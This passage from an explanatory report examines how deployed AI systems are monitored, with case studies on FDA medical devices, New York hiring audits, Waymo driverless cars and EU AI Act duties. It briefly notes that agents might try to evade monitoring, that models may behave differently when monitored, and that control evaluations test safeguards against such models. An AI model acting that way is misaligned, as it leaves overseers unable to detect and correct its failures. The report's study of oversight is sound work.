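
Most of these methods assume that each case has a correct answer. Many requests to chatbots, such as for advice on whether to leave a job, don't have one. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposals to predictive models and note that generative systems bring further problems, including changes in prompts, random variation between answers and invented information.

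Vadlamani and colleagues propose monitoring whether a system violates specific constraints, with an estimate of the uncertainty. This doesn't require one correct answer, but someone still has to define the constraints. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much work on AI safety assumes people will recognize unsafe behavior when they see it, which is too vague for a statistical test. A monitor could check a log to see whether an agent deleted a file without permission, but deciding whether a chatbot flattered a user requires judgment.

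The overall violation rate also depends on how people use the model. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers and software developers use the same model very differently. If a kind of request that leads to more violations becomes more popular, the overall rate will rise even if the model behaves as before. Monitors therefore need separate rates for different uses, which brings back the problem of small samples.

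No team can read millions of conversations, so companies use other AI models as graders. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers break a rule, and the grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. The measured violation rate will be about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. If an update to the grader raises its false positive rate to 3%, the measured rate will rise to about 3.9% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The company can correct for this by having people check a random sample of the grader's decisions. Vadlamani and colleagues raise the same concern by asking who audits an AI auditor.

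Errors are harder to count for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that breaks a rule in one step out of 1,000 will do so in about 5% of tasks that take 50 steps, so monitoring reports have to specify whether a rate is per step or per task. Unlike a credit score, an agent might also try to evade monitoring. Vadlamani and colleagues cite "control evaluations", which test safeguards against models that try to get around them.

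Access limits what each monitor can see. A company's own staff can examine the model and its training data, while outside researchers can usually only send it requests and read the answers. Users see failures in everyday use that neither group may have thought to test for.

### Signals for each source of harm

The table pairs each of Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm with the signals most likely to expose it. These pairings are inferences from how the methods work. The last column lists measurements that can look normal while the problem continues.

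| Source of harm | Signals that could expose it | Measurements that can look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Gaps between groups in decisions, judged by a standard from outside the data | Accuracy against past records |
| Representation bias | Tests for changed inputs; error rates by group, with extra cases from small groups | Overall accuracy |
| Measurement bias | Comparison with a more direct measure of the target | Any check against the same proxy |
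| Aggregation bias | Comparison of scores with outcomes within each group | Average scores compared with average outcomes |
| Learning bias | Error rates on rare kinds of cases before and after a change to the model | Overall accuracy |
| Evaluation bias | A gap between test results and accuracy on a random sample of real cases | Benchmark scores |
| Deployment bias | Records of where and how people use the system; override rates; outcomes with and without it | Accuracy of the model on its own |

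## What monitoring finds in practice

These signals help only if an organization collects the data, someone reads the results, and someone has the power to change or stop the system. How often that happens varies widely between fields.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of people who build, run and evaluate AI systems. The researchers' agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers and sorted them, along with the workshop remarks, into six categories of monitoring.

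| Category | Main question | A problem that practitioners or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | No correct answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How do people use the system, and does it serve them well? | Little knowledge of who the users are |
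| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Few checks for breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people and society? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, while security made up a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. If so, the gap is serious, because in several of the experiments described earlier the outcome depended more on how people used a system than on the knowledge it contained.

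A lack of ground truth and missing baselines came up in both the workshops and the papers. Without an error rate measured at release, an organization that later finds a rate of 12% can't tell whether the system has got worse. Workshop participants also wanted agreed limits that would trigger a review, and some did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly.

Many organizations know little about who uses their systems, or how. One participant pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. A company that develops a model may never learn what its customers' customers do with it, and employees sometimes use chatbots for work through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Feedback from pop-up surveys is skewed because mostly unhappy users respond.

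Incident data have a weakness similar to that of the failure repositories described earlier. One participant said the incidents people monitor "are so dependent on news coverage". Each public database uses its own criteria, and no central body receives reports. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to a security flaw.

All of this is expert opinion. NIST's staff took notes instead of recording the workshops, and they counted how often people raised each problem. Frequent complaints about drift show that practitioners worry about it, but not how many systems drift or how much damage results. Estimating either requires records of actual failures, which some fields keep.

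### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. By August 2024 it had authorized 950 devices that use AI. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools included a plan for surveillance after release. Hospitals can monitor a tool even if its manufacturer has no plan, but Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

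Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain problems with devices to the FDA, including malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. (The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product types account for only 82%.)

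A product with many reports isn't necessarily bad, since the database doesn't record how often people use each device and some manufacturers may report more diligently than others. In one report on the glucose monitor, the user had used expired test strips. By contrast, a platform for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

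The reports also lack basic details. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two events were classified as deaths, but neither report identified the device as the cause.

A more basic limitation is that each report covers one event. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but no single patient's report would reveal that. Babic and colleagues found that the reporting categories also have no place for drift or for higher error rates in one group. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs would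 probably have generated no reports, since it did what its developers intended.

Recalls show which problems led a manufacturer to act. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November 2024, manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices studied, some of them several times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all devices cleared through the same process. The newness of many AI devices may explain part of the difference, since a device on sale for one year can't yet have been recalled in its fifth.

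Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through a process that doesn't require manufacturers to test them on patients first. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. It examined 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. It estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty around each estimate was much larger than the difference between them. Problems with how people used the device were the most commonly reported,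 affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices.

Ren and colleagues' data also suggest that incident reports often give no warning of a recall. The researchers searched the FDA's database and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found nothing in either source. Another seven appeared only in the European notices, so US regulators could learn from those notices. The search relied on device and manufacturer names and may have missed some reports.

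Recalls are an imperfect measure of AI errors, too. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, and the reported problems included temperature and contamination. Manufacturers can also fix software with an update that nobody labels a recall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had been recalled, a lower rate than for devices without AI. Recall counts can't show whether AI devices are safer or people notice fewer of their faults.

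The FDA wants more monitoring but has not yet decided what to ask for. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance that manufacturers should "in general" have a plan for monitoring performance after release. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in January 2025 the agency published its draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, and that it aims to finalize this guidance in the year starting October 2026. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions, but it proposed no new policy. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) again asked for views on monitoring, this time for devices that use generative AI.

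Better data may come from a new project. On December 3, 2026, ECRI, the nonprofit that warned about health chatbots, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). The contract is too new to have produced results. ECRI had already expanded its problem-reporting network in August to capture AI errors in patient care (ECRI, 2026).

### Hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as US regulators do under the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the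 tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has no such tool, believes the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it, so these numbers don't show how many employers broke the law.

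The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the department itself checked 32 companies, it found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

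Complaints were unlikely to reveal much because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Even full compliance would have left gaps in what the audits showed, because the city's rules let employers share an audit based on pooled data, and pooling hid the differences between positions that Bommasani and colleagues found in their hiring study. The law has produced some published audits, but neither review measured whether hiring became fairer.

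### Driverless cars

A car crash is much easier to observe than a biased rejection. It causes damage, often has witnesses and sometimes leads to a police report, and the car's sensors record what happened. US federal rules also require companies to report crashes that involve their driverless cars.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, analyzed such records from more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

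Chance is unlikely to explain the reduction over so many miles. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. Even if Waymo's count were 30 higher or lower by chance, the reduction would still be between 79% and 85%. The choice of comparison is a more serious problem, because people don't report every minor crash and human drivers cover different roads. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although outsiders can check its crash counts against the federal reports.

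In November 2026, Waymo's cars failed in a way that this comparison does not measure. According to Fortune, several entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

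Both findings can be true. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions at the closure, so the incident doesn't add to a count of injury crashes. Construction closures are also a small part of all driving, so an overall average can hide a failure there, as it can for a small group of patients. But highway patrol officers were present at the incident, and the state had the power to restrict the cars before the failure injured anyone.

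### Why the three fields differ

| | Medical devices | Hiring tools | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are errors visible? | Sometimes, and often late | Rarely | Usually |
| Who must report? | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, for individual events | Employers, if they decide that the law covers their tool | Operators, for crashes |
| Who can act? | The FDA, manufacturers and hospitals | A city department, mostly after complaints | Regulators, and an operator that can stop its whole fleet |

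Visible errors seem to matter most, because the other two conditions depend on them. A manufacturer can't report a misdiagnosis that nobody has noticed, and a city can't investigate complaints that applicants have no reason to make. Once people notice errors, a duty to report them turns scattered observations into a record others can study. New York's law created a duty but let employers decide whether it applied to them, and it required a yearly summary instead of a record of outcomes.

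Monitoring achieves little if nobody acts on the results. UK police chiefs had a laboratory's measurements of bias in their face search software and still went back to the lower threshold. Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers usually have to correct a deployed system too quickly to fully retrain the model. Stopping part of the service, as Waymo did, gives engineers time to find a better repair.

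Waymo also has an advantage that the table leaves out. It both develops its cars' driving system and operates the fleet, so it sees the failures and can fix their cause. When a hospital uses a medical device, only the manufacturer can change the model, and it may never hear about the mistakes the hospital sees. The fields also differ in other ways, such as the number of companies involved, so this comparison suggests what helps but doesn't prove it.

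Chatbots fall between these cases. Their developers can also see the conversations and the model, and can change the model within hours. But they rarely learn what happened afterwards, such as whether someone who asked about chest pain went to hospital.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires monitoring more directly than US law does. Providers of high-risk systems must follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organizations that use these systems must monitor how they operate, inform the provider of risks, and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

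Providers must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. They generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. This definition is broader than that of the FDA's reporting system, which concentrates on injuries and malfunctions. But a provider can report discrimination only if someone has compared the tool's results across groups.

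The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate rules have applied since August 2, 2025 to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, mainly the most capable ones. Their developers must track and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026.

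### Cost, privacy and responsibility

Participants in NIST's workshops said that thorough monitoring is expensive, especially if people have to check the results or an AI agent's tasks are long. Customers may not want to pay for it, and a company that spends money on monitoring can be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Small random samples cost less but can miss problems in small groups.

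Some companies argue that they already monitor their devices enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes requests that the agency rely on manufacturers' current quality systems, which include procedures for handling complaints and faulty products. This would avoid duplicate paperwork and should work for faults that users notice. It would work less well for a device that is wrong too often across many patients, because no single complaint would show the pattern. A quality system could cover such errors if it also required manufacturers to compare predictions with outcomes.

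The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects more broadly that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. That is a real risk if regulators add monitoring without removing any existing requirement, but monitoring can also replace some pre-release testing. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would let patients use a device while evidence accumulates.

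Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring. Logs of a therapy chatbot contain some of the most sensitive things people write, and companies often can't legally share them without consent. Rao and colleagues describe tools, such as Anthropic's Clio, that report patterns across many conversations without showing individual ones. These tools protect users but remove details an investigator may need. When Claude's answers got worse in 2025, Anthropic's privacy limits slowed the search for the cause. Checking for bias also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Asking people to volunteer this information respects their choice but leaves gaps, as it did in the hiring data.

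There is no consensus on who should monitor deployed AI systems. Developers, the organizations that use a system and its individual users each see only part of what happens, so each can reasonably argue that another is better placed to monitor it. The EU gives providers and users of high-risk systems separate duties, but this depends on the two sharing information that both may prefer to keep private. It also does little for models that anyone can download and modify, because the original developer cannot monitor or withdraw them.

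One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" ECRI's chief executive has urged hospitals to settle how they will detect a device's failures and who can take it offline when they buy it, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Agreeing on this takes very little effort, and without an agreement a hospital could detect a failing device and still keep using it.
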